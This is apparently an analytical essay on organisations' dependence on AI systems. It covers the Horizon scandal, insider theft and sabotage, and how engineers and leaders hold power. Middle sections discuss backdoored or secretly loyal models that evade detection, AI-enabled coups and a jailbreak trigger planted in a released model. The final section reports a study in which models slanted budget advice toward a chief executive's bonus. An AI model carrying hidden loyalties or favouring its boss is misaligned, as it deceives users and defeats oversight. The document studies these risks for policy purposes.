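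Fujitsu and a company it owned built and ran Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run branches, usually had to make up any shortfall that Horizon showed. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Many of the accused insisted that they had not taken any money and could not explain the shortfalls.

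In the High Court's December 2019 judgment on Horizon in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. He therefore rejected the premise that only the subpostmaster could change a branch's accounts, which had suggested that the subpostmaster was responsible for a shortfall. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team in the early 2000s, gave evidence about how engineers changed the data. In the original version of Horizon, an entry made by an engineer could look like the subpostmaster's own.

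The Post Office had publicly denied that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely, including in 2015, after a BBC documentary raised the question. The public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams later examined what Post Office managers knew. In 2014 the consultants Deloitte had told the Post Office that Fujitsu could add transactions centrally, without a subpostmaster's acceptance. In early 2015 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, was preparing to appear before a parliamentary committee and emailed colleagues to ask for "the true answer" on remote access. She wrote that she needed to say it was not possible.

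An agency's assurance that its supplier has no access is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked the accounts and logs. The person in charge may not know, and may be hoping for a particular answer. People with a complaint about the system are in an even worse position, because they can't see who else has accessed it. Roll's evidence mattered so much because he had done the work himself.

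The comparison with Claude fails in several ways. Fujitsu ran Horizon as a service and its engineers needed access to keep it going, whereas Anthropic delivered a model for others to run. The Post Office and Fujitsu both had an interest in protecting Horizon's reputation, while the Pentagon tried to prove that Anthropic had access and gave up. A small change in a model's judgment might also be harder to prove than a false entry in a branch's accounts. The accounts can, at least in principle, be checked against receipts and cash, but no similar record shows what the model's judgment should have been.

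Remote access was only one of Horizon's problems. Fraser found that bugs could create false shortfalls without an engineer's involvement, and he did not find that Fujitsu's staff were stealing from branches. The access mattered because it disproved the claim that nobody outside a branch could have changed its figures.

### Stopping a system and replacing it

After the president's order of 27 February, some agencies quickly stopped using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. An agency that only wants to stop using an outside model needs little more than someone who can change its firewall settings.

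Replacing an AI system that a government already uses is difficult. The Pentagon allowed its own offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth, who had just called the company a security risk, required it to keep supplying them for up to six months. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that nobody had a complete list of those dependencies. Trade associations told the court that their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government, and were unsure how the rules applied to products that already contained work done with Claude.

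Horizon is a much worse case of dependence. The Post Office has extended Fujitsu's contract more than once since the 2019 judgment because it had no replacement ready.

To replace a model, an agency needs staff who can test the new one on the agency's real work, rewrite the configuration for it and recognise when the results are worse. These tasks may be split among three people or fall to one overworked person. Neither court needed to ask how many such people the Pentagon employs, and the published rulings don't include a number.

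Audit offices have found agencies short of people who can maintain much older technology. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016) that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. The agency owned those programs outright and no supplier could have switched them off, but it still depended on a few people who had already retired.

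In a survey by Britain's National Audit Office for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), 70% of the government bodies surveyed described a lack of skills as a barrier to adopting AI. In 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that about half the digital and data posts advertised in civil service campaigns in 2024 had gone unfilled. These figures cover skills in general, but they make it likely that many agencies have only one or two people who understand a given AI system. No audit office seems to have counted them.

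### What a contract can require

An agency has most bargaining power before it signs. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on a single AI vendor, for example through terms on the transfer of knowledge and on moving data and models elsewhere. Several terms would deal directly with the problems in these cases:

- The supplier and any contractor list every account that can change or stop the system, and the agency gets the access logs. The Post Office could have used such a list to answer its chief executive's question in an afternoon.
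- The agency receives a full copy of the configuration and its change history, including system prompts, filters and the exact model version.
- The supplier gives notice of each new version and keeps the old one available until the agency has finished its tests.
- The supplier discloses what it has trained the model to refuse, as far as it knows, and names someone who can deal with unexpected refusals.
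- The supplier helps with a move to a competitor for a fixed period, even if the two sides have fallen out.

The last term would have mattered less in Anthropic's case because Amodei repeatedly offered such help, but an agency should not count on every supplier it dismisses to do the same.

Documentation has the limits that Naur described. A contract can partly overcome them by requiring the supplier's engineers to work alongside the agency's staff for the first few months, but the agency must have staff available to do this.

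Hiring a second supplier protects an agency if the first quarrels with it, goes bankrupt or suddenly changes its terms. After the Pentagon cancelled its $200 million contract with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to provide its technology to the military. But hiring a second supplier also gives a second group of outsiders some control, and a prompt tuned for one model may work badly on another. If only one employee at the agency can configure either model, both systems stop improving when that person leaves.

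The easiest way to test a replacement is to use it on a quiet day. The tax office could switch its letters to the second model for the day, tell the first supplier's engineers not to help, and see whether its own staff can get acceptable letters out by the evening.

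## Insider risk: theft, sabotage and hidden changes

An organisation that has listed every account with access to its AI system still has to trust the people who use those accounts. Insider risk includes their honest mistakes. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes an American government task force that counts harm an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". That definition covers the LiteLLM staff who published a key by mistake in May 2026 as well as spies and thieves.

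Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, prefer a narrower definition, in which an insider is someone who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". This excludes most honest mistakes. They report that until 2023 the British government's authority on personnel security called people insiders if they exploited their access for unauthorised purposes, or intended to. It now uses the word for anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. That includes every employee, as well as former staff such as an engineer who left last month. Counts of insider incidents can therefore cover very different things, depending on the definition used.

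An insider can damage any of three properties that security specialists distinguish: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An engineer who copies the system prompt of a health insurer's assistant for a competitor damages its confidentiality, though the assistant works as well as before. An engineer who secretly makes the assistant discourage customers from filing claims damages its integrity. An engineer who deletes the assistant's files, or refuses to hand over the only password, damages its availability.

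### What known insiders have done

The best-documented AI case is a theft from Google by Linwei Ding, who joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train large models. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

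In January 2026 a jury found Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The secrets concerned how Google builds and runs the machines that train its models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of changing how any model behaved.

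On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room. It fired one of its engineers, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on 6 November and faces up to five years in prison if convicted, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's.

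ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that a camera had filmed him checking behind the television, according to the FBI, and that he had no authority to enter the room. OpenAI has seen no sign that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings. If the accusation is true, the target was know-how that people share in conversation, which restricting access to files does not protect. The RAND researchers had included such know-how in their list of where AI secrets exist.

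Davis Lu, a developer at the American power management company Eaton, made ordinary company software unavailable to its users. On 9 September 2019 Eaton placed him on leave and asked for his laptop. Code that he had planted then locked out thousands of users around the world, according to Security Affairs' *Former developer jailed after deploying kill-switch malware at Ohio firm*. The code's name was an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory" (Active Directory was the company's register of accounts). A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. In August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*. The department put the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

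An employer that distrusts an engineer will normally cancel the engineer's access first, but in Lu's case this triggered the damage. To guard against this, a company needs someone else who knows the system well enough to look for such traps beforehand and repair the system afterwards. A team with only one expert would struggle to provide that person.

An insider can also do harm by refusing to help. In 2008 Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, would not give his managers the passwords, which nobody else had. The network kept running, but the city could not administer it, and so had very little practical control over it despite its formal authority. Childs eventually gave the passwords to the mayor, who visited him in jail, and in 2010 a jury convicted him. Pistillo and colleagues list this among famous insider cases.

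Only one of the criminal or disciplinary cases involves tampering with model training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied rumours that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. The next month it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. This is ByteDance's side of a dispute, and even by its account no customer used the model.

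None of these people is known to have changed what a deployed AI system told its users. The clearest public examples of such changes are the two unapproved edits to Grok's system prompt in 2025. Both edits were to written instructions, so anyone with access to the prompt could read them if they thought to check.

### Changes hidden in a model's training

Someone who can influence a model's training could change its behaviour without leaving an instruction for anyone to read. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe what such changes might look like in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They use "AI integrity" to mean that a model, its data and its infrastructure have had no secret or unauthorised changes. They argue that integrity gets less attention than availability and confidentiality. Companies work hard to keep their services running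 because they lose money when a service is down. RAND had published a detailed framework for protecting weights from theft, but nobody had done the same for integrity.

They divide attacks on integrity into model sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. (Lu's lockout was sabotage in the everyday sense but would not count as model sabotage.) Subversion comes in three forms: ideological bias; triggered behaviour, known as a backdoor; and secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. The middle column of the table gives invented examples involving the health insurer's assistant, and the last column gives Banerjee and Aarne's assessment.

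| Change | What the assistant might do | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| Model sabotage | Misread policy documents more often | Fairly easy, because performance tests reveal the decline |
| Ideological bias | Disparage public health care whenever a customer mentions it | Fairly easy, because it appears whenever testers raise the subject |
| Triggered behaviour | Recommend one particular clinic, but only when a certain cue appears | Harder |
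| Secret loyalty | Look for ways to help one person, in any task and without a cue | Hardest, once models are capable of it |

The first two assessments seem right that people would notice something wrong, but too optimistic about what would follow. When users complained that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes, which were its own well-meant changes. The complaints would have looked the same if an insider had caused a similar decline on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne concede that people disagree about what counts as unbiased. They add that a bias is hard to trace to particular training examples, or to remove without making the model less capable. Testers could therefore agree that a model leans one way and still not know whether anybody intended it.

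Researchers have already produced triggered behaviour in experiments. In 2025 Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who had extracted ChatGPT's prompt, gave a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek a trigger that let users get past its safeguards. Pliny did not work at DeepSeek, so the episode is evidence that such changes can reach a released model, but not that employees make them.

Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most serious long-term danger. They wrote that current models lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to scheme on someone's behalf, but might soon acquire them. In their view, secret loyalty differs from triggered behaviour mainly in how capable the model is, so the same tampering could produce a crude bias in a weak model and a persistent, adaptable agent in a strong one. Models have become much more capable during 2026, so the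 judgment that they cannot yet scheme in this way needs regular checking. No case of a secret loyalty in a deployed model is publicly known.

### Why a trained-in change is hard to find

When an engineer changes a line of ordinary code, a colleague can compare the old and new versions, find the line that differs and work out what it does. The colleague can compare versions of a system prompt in the same way, even if its effect is difficult to predict. Changes made through training can't be read like this, because a model learns its behaviour from an enormous number of examples, and a round of training can slightly shift a large share of its billions of weights, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. An engineer who compares the weights before and after will see many small differences, but no readable instruction to recommend a particular clinic, for example. Tests of the model's behaviour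 can also miss such a change.

An investigator can instead look at how the company trained the model. OpenAI found the source of its goblins by auditing reward signals and datasets, and an investigator looking for a deliberate change would need similar records and someone who could interpret them. If only two researchers understand how the model was trained and one of them is the suspect, the investigator has to rely on the other.

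Banerjee and Aarne worry about insiders at both ends of the hierarchy. Senior executives can often override security controls, so a hidden change made on their orders is a separate problem. Junior researchers and engineers work directly with training data and weights, and their work attracts less notice than an executive's decisions. Foreign intelligence services also recruit company staff, so employees in either group may be acting for someone else.

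It is unclear which crime a person would commit by subverting a model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but Ding's acquittal on those counts indicates how hard it can be to prove the connection. In other cases prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that Lu broke. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has applied it to an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access. Lu also had legitimate access, but he could hardly argue that locking out thousands of colleagues was part of his job, whereas an engineer employed to adjust a model's answers could argue that the changes were part of theirs.

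### How often does it happen?

The known cases of insiders tampering with AI systems are too few to show how often it happens. Most came to light because the employer chose to act or the insider was conspicuous. ByteDance made its statement after rumours had spread online, and OpenAI called in the FBI. The edits to Grok were blatant enough for users to notice, and Lu put his own name in his code. An engineer who made one small change to a model and left on good terms would probably not appear in any public record.

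Companies can also keep much of what they find private. Disclosure laws mostly cover incidents that expose personal data, injure someone or matter to investors, so an employer can usually deal privately with a failed theft or a change it reversed in time. Even a prosecution may not identify the employer. The authorities did not name Lu's company, but a local news site did, according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025). The complaint in the OpenAI case did not name the company either, though OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

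Criminal cases take years as well. Almost six years passed between Lu's lockout and his sentence, and more than four between Ding's first uploads and his sentence. Court records in 2026 therefore mostly cover what insiders did before many organisations used language models. They would contain few cases of tampering with AI even if such tampering had since become common.

Expert opinion is little help in estimating how likely insider attacks are. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks on AI integrity "moderately likely", and less likely than attacks by states, but give no probability. Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as an immature discipline despite decades of practice, with little evidence behind many of its customs. Security vendors publish surveys with much more definite figures, but these are weak evidence because the vendors benefit from alarming results, the firms that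 respond may be unusual, and a survey may count careless mistakes together with deliberate attacks.

To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many people could have changed a system as well as how many did. Suppose ten companies reported that 3,000 of their staff in total could alter a deployed model or its configuration, and that over three years they had caught two doing so deliberately without permission. That would be two cases in 9,000 person-years, or one for every 4,500. Because chance has a large effect on such small counts, the true rate of cases that companies catch might plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,250 person-years to one in 37,000.

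The companies would also have missed some cases. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to organise exercises in which intelligence staff test AI companies' security and private firms try to corrupt advanced models. They intend the exercises to find weaknesses, but the results would also give a rough estimate of the share of planted changes that companies detect. If the companies in the example caught one planted change in five, the best estimate would rise from one case per 4,500 person-years to one per 900. This estimate would still be approximate, because real insiders may be better or worse than the testers at hiding changes.

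Banerjee and Aarne also propose a centre through which AI developers and national security agencies would share information about threats. It could collect the reports, provided that companies told it about failed attempts and uneventful years as well as successful attacks. Each report would have to record whether an incident was a mistake or deliberate, whether the insider had damaged secrecy, integrity or availability, which part of the system was involved, and how long it took to notice. Companies would probably report more honestly if the centre published only totals.

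The reports should also record whether a person or an AI agent made the change. If an agent operates through an engineer's account, the access log may contain only the engineer's name, and an investigator could blame the engineer for something the agent did. Pistillo and colleagues argue that agencies should treat AI models themselves as insiders, because models now have authorised access to sensitive systems and have attempted sabotage in experiments. They accept that misconduct in an artificial test does not mean a model will behave the same way in real use.

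Even a rough rate would help an organisation decide what to prepare for. At one case per 900 person-years, a hospital with four engineers who can change its assistant would expect deliberate tampering about once in 225 years. If one engineer in ten resigns each year, the hospital will lose one about every two and a half years, so it should plan for resignations first. A company with 1,000 employees with this access and hundreds of millions of users would expect roughly one case of tampering a year, and a single case could affect more people than the hospital will ever treat.

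## Whether engineers or their leaders gain the power

When only a few engineers know how to run an organization's AI systems, they may gain power over its leaders, or the leaders may only have fewer people to control. A hospital that expects to lose one of its four AI engineers every few years has good reason to keep them happy, and the engineers might use that to get higher pay or to refuse a change they dislike. But the hospital's director can also dismiss them, and four people are few enough to persuade or frighten one by one.

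### The only people who could repair the machines

In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier described the factories of France's state tobacco monopoly. Rules settled almost everything there, including who got which job, but they could not prevent machines from breaking down. When a machine broke down, the production workers could only wait for a maintenance worker to repair it. They took care not to offend the maintenance workers, even though the maintenance workers had no formal authority over them. The foremen were supposed to run the shop floor, but they did not understand the repairs well enough to challenge the maintenance workers.

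To protect this position, the maintenance workers explained nothing to the machine operators. They ignored the blueprints and written instructions, and made these documents disappear from the factories. They adjusted each machine individually, and only they knew the settings.

Naur's programmers could not write down everything they knew, whereas Crozier's maintenance workers did not want to. If an AI engineer never explains the odd lines in a system prompt, a manager would find it hard to tell whether the engineer is unable to, unwilling to, or too busy.

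Crozier also thought that experts tend to undermine their own power when they succeed, because once they understand a problem well enough to turn the solution into a routine, other people can follow it. An engineer who wants to keep her influence therefore has a reason to put off writing documentation.

David Hickson and four colleagues (1971) built a more general theory in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*. They argued that a department gains power if it copes with uncertainty for other departments, if its work is central, and if nobody else can do that work. Facing uncertainty is not enough, because a department that cannot handle it does not help the others. Centrality depends on how many other departments rely on the work, and on how quickly and badly the organisation suffers if the work stops.

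Suppose a health insurer has one engineer who can stop its assistant from promising payments it shouldn't, and one analyst who writes a monthly report on how customers use it. By this theory the engineer has much more power, even if both are equally skilled and hard to replace. If the engineer stops work, the insurer could have a serious problem by the afternoon, whereas managers may not notice for weeks if the analyst stops.

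Hickson's group tested the theory on 28 departments in seven organisations, mostly breweries, and published the results in 1974. Coping with uncertainty had the strongest link to power. The sample was small, and the researchers compared departments with each other, not employees with their chief executive. That difference matters because a chief executive can change the conditions on which power depends in the theory, for example by hiring a second engineer or buying a product that doesn't need one.

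### What staff have won by refusing

Terry Childs, a San Francisco network engineer, seems to have met all the conditions. In 2008 only he had the passwords to a network that carried most of the city's data traffic. On 9 July his managers told him they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords, and he gave them some that did not work. Police arrested him a few days later, and a judge set bail at $5 million. He withheld the working passwords until 21 July.

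Childs's power lasted 12 days, and he could not use it to make the city do anything he wanted. He did not get his job back, and in 2010 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Childs said he was protecting the network from people who would have damaged it. Even if he was right, one engineer acting alone and illegally had very little chance of winning.

The employees of OpenAI did much better in November 2023. On Friday the 17th the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following Monday most of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter, and the number of signatures soon passed 700. They threatened to join Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted him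 out left the board. (One of the three, Ilya Sutskever, had signed the letter himself.)

Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not have run the company without the staff or replaced them before customers and investors left too. Unlike Childs, the employees were acting legally, were almost unanimous and had another employer ready to hire them.

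The letter is weaker evidence of staff power over leaders than it looks, because the staff were trying to restore a leader. They also had a large financial interest in doing so, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on a 2024 podcast that employees had heard the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The case doesn't show whether 700 people would have signed a letter against their chief executive.

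An engineer who cannot organise colleagues can still leave for a competitor. In January 2026, three members of the founding team left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up valued at $12 billion, to return to OpenAI, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026). A start-up has to take the threat of such departures seriously. But engineers who leave lose their influence over the system they worked on, and in this case their move strengthened the leaders of a larger rival.

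### Why staff seldom use this power

In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. They were highly trained, and flights depended on them from minute to minute. Two days later President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military staff and controllers who had not joined the strike kept a reduced service going while the government trained replacements, which took years. The strikers had correctly believed they would be hard to replace, but they had wrongly expected this to stop the government from replacing them.

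AI companies have also been willing to lose researchers. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers in the months after Altman's return. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever, worked on safety. Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. It was unclear what information they had supposedly leaked.

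A leader can also weaken a group by reorganising it. The Next Web lists three OpenAI teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI and no longer exist:

- OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023, with a pledge of 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
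- The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned.
- The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026.

A fourth case is disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson denied this in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and said that research leaders in areas such as cybersecurity and biology all reported to the head of safety.

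Hickson's theory helps explain why safety teams might be easy to reorganise. Their knowledge may be as scarce as anyone's, but their departure does not immediately stop ChatGPT from working. The engineers who keep the servers running would be much harder to sideline, though they may have less reason to object to what the company does.

Staff also disagree with each other. A petition called Pacing the Frontier drew 394 signatures from OpenAI employees, a minority of a workforce that had grown to several thousand since 2023. Anyone who signs such a petition early risks being one of very few names on it. This is less of a problem in a small team, where two engineers can easily agree to refuse an instruction, but their employer then needs to find only two replacements.

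### How AI could free leaders from their staff

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI will shift power to leaders, perhaps far enough for a small group to take over a country. Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper. They are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning strategy and designing weapons. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to attempt a takeover.

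"AI-Enabled Coups" starts from the observation that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies and employees have to turn up for work. A leader whose AI systems could do all this would no longer need to persuade anybody. In the paper's example, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. The system will therefore carry out legal but unethical instructions that the engineers it replaced might have refused.

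An AI workforce would make it easier to give a model a secret loyalty. A chief executive could order the company's AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could do the same to their successors. Governments and armies might eventually buy these models without knowing about the loyalty.

Leaders might also get exclusive use of the most capable models. A company could restrict its employees' access for good security reasons, while its chief executive demanded a version with no safeguards or monitoring, arguing that he would get more done. He would then have far better advice on strategy, law and hacking than anyone who wanted to stop him.

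Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge that all this depends on AI much more capable than the models of April 2025. They also wrote that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model at that time would have taken so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed. If that is right, the technical staff of an AI company have been an important safeguard.

A leader could remove that safeguard without wanting to seize power. Stix and colleagues describe AI research as the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, and expect companies to automate it to stay ahead of competitors. Researchers are also expensive, so companies have the most reason to replace the employees with the strongest bargaining position.

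### Have rulers really needed so many people?

The idea that rulers need cooperation is much older than AI. In his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out that the governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their rulers. He added that a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, without their agreement, but he had to lead his own guards like men, with their willing support.

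In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives evidence on both sides. Officers who seized power in Ghana had to hand it back because many parts of society were unhappy with how they governed. But a minority of an army can take over a country even if most soldiers don't want it to. Davidson draws on the book *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side. In one common tactic, the plotters gather the senior officers, announce that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it.

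The premise is therefore too strong if it means that rulers need most people's active help. They need active help from a few and inaction from the rest, though they may struggle to govern for long that way. A weaker premise makes AI-enabled coups more worrying in one way, because AI would have to replace only those few. Davidson thinks that secret loyalties in a tenth of an army's AI systems could be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing in a crisis. But the weaker premise also makes AI less of a break with the past, because small groups could already do a great deal without it.

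A company executive who wants to secretly change a deployed AI system needs one or two engineers to make the change and the other engineers not to check for it.

### A few lines of code at FTX

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is a well-documented case of this kind, although FTX did not sell AI. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was one of the exchange's customers. At his trial in New York in October 2023, FTX's chief technology officer, Gary Wang, testified that he and another senior engineer, Nishad Singh, had written special privileges for Alameda into the exchange's software on Bankman-Fried's instructions.

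One setting let Alameda's balance fall below zero, so it could withdraw money it did not have. Alameda also had a credit line of $65 billion, far larger than any other customer's. The software automatically closed other traders' positions when they lost too much, but not Alameda's. On 31 July 2019, the day the negative-balance setting was added, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". When FTX failed, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing.

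Bankman-Fried testified that he asked only for protection against mistaken liquidations and did not know how the engineers had provided it. Wang and Singh had pleaded guilty and hoped for lighter sentences, which gave them a reason to blame him. But prosecutors also showed the jury the code, and the jury convicted him on all seven counts.

FTX had a few hundred employees, but Bankman-Fried needed only two engineers, Wang and Singh, to write the code that favoured Alameda. Their know-how should have given them power over him, since the exchange depended on them and they would have been very hard to replace. They could have refused, and he could probably not have written the code himself. But they were not independent of him. Wang had met him at a mathematics camp when they were teenagers, Singh was a friend of his brother's, and both lived with him in the Bahamas.

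Other employees came close to exposing the arrangement. Adam Yedidia, a developer, testified that in June 2022 he discovered that Alameda owed FTX about $8 billion. He asked Bankman-Fried about it, who said the company was no longer "bulletproof" but would probably be so again in six months to three years. Yedidia trusted him and stayed until November, when he learned that Alameda had repaid its lenders with customers' money. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that employees at an exchange owned by FTX had found the code that favoured Alameda months before the collapse and raised it with their boss. Noticing the problem was not enough to stop it when employees kept trusting their leaders or complained only to them.

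### What automation does to the number of witnesses

The more engineers a leader needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse an improper instruction and report it. If each engineer independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, with two engineers and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, with 20. If AI does all the work, the chance of a report is zero unless the AI refuses or somebody else finds out.

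People do not decide independently, and a leader will not choose them at random. Someone who can pick the two most loyal engineers out of 20 has a much better chance of keeping a secret than the 19% figure implies, as FTX illustrates. Automation could therefore make little difference in an organisation where two friends of the chief executive can already change the system. It would matter most where a change now needs many people from different teams, as training a large model usually does.

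OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of that work AI can already do. In November 2026 it estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

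These percentages don't measure how much of OpenAI's research can be done without people. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and presumably kept some that they expected the agents to fail. Many research projects also take weeks. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take an afternoon, somebody still has to handle the other half and fit the results together. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI described people as "still central to AI development".

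Uneven automation may strengthen some engineers' position for a while. When agents can monitor a training run but usually fail at writing the code that serves models, the people who write that code become harder to replace than the people who used to monitor the runs. But people who monitor training runs are well placed to notice an unexplained dataset or a reward signal that nobody discussed. If companies automate monitoring first, they may lose the people who could notice such things well before they can do without human engineers.

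In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a project. Senior staff make most of those decisions. A company could keep humans in charge of every such decision and still employ far fewer people who see how the work gets done.

Automation could also increase scrutiny. AI workers could review every change to a model, which no human team has time to do, and report anything suspicious to several people at once. Companies might hire more people to direct and check the extra work. Whether scrutiny increases depends partly on who configures the AI reviewers, since they would add very little if the chief executive could quietly switch off their reports.

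A leader who replaces engineers with AI also needs to test whether the AI workers are loyal to him, and he probably doesn't know how. He must rely on an engineer, another AI, or the company that supplied the AI workers. Davidson and his colleagues note that a senior employee could insert a secret loyalty too. Until leaders can check the AI's loyalty themselves, automation may leave them dependent on fewer engineers than before.

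### Would an AI employee favour the boss?

So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, tested whether models slant their advice to favour the person they report to without being asked. They invented a company whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if its operating income for the year reached $9.8 million. A model had to recommend how much to spend on items such as a $75,000 research programme. Cutting it would raise this year's income at the expense of later years.

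In some trials the company was on course to miss the target by $30,000, so a cut could save the bonus. In others it would reach the target anyway. The researchers also varied two sentences in the system prompt to tell the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. All the models had instructions to be objective and to consider long-term value. There were 5,757 successful trials with eight models.

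When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1% of the budget on average, compared with 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor and 3.5% for those that reported to the board. Because some of this extra cutting is a reasonable response to disappointing income, So and Imas looked at the difference between the chief executive's models and the auditor's, which was 3.8 percentage points, or $2,850 on a $75,000 programme. They found no such pattern for an equipment purchase that could not affect the bonus.

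The main result is uncertain because the 3.8-point difference fell short of the usual standard for significance, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.065), which is easier to pass than a two-sided one. A follow-up with four models is more convincing. Every model reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive of similar rank. The extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 points when it went to the other executive (p = 0.008, also one-sided).

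Several of the eight models that So and Imas call "frontier", including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 3 Mini, were small or old by 2026. Three of the eight, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, did not make significantly larger cuts for the chief executive when the bonus was at risk. In a later experiment, the researchers left one model out of the main analysis after it showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. Including it reduced the estimated effect from 7.8 points to 4.2. They also did not test human advisers, who might favour the boss much more because they have careers to protect.

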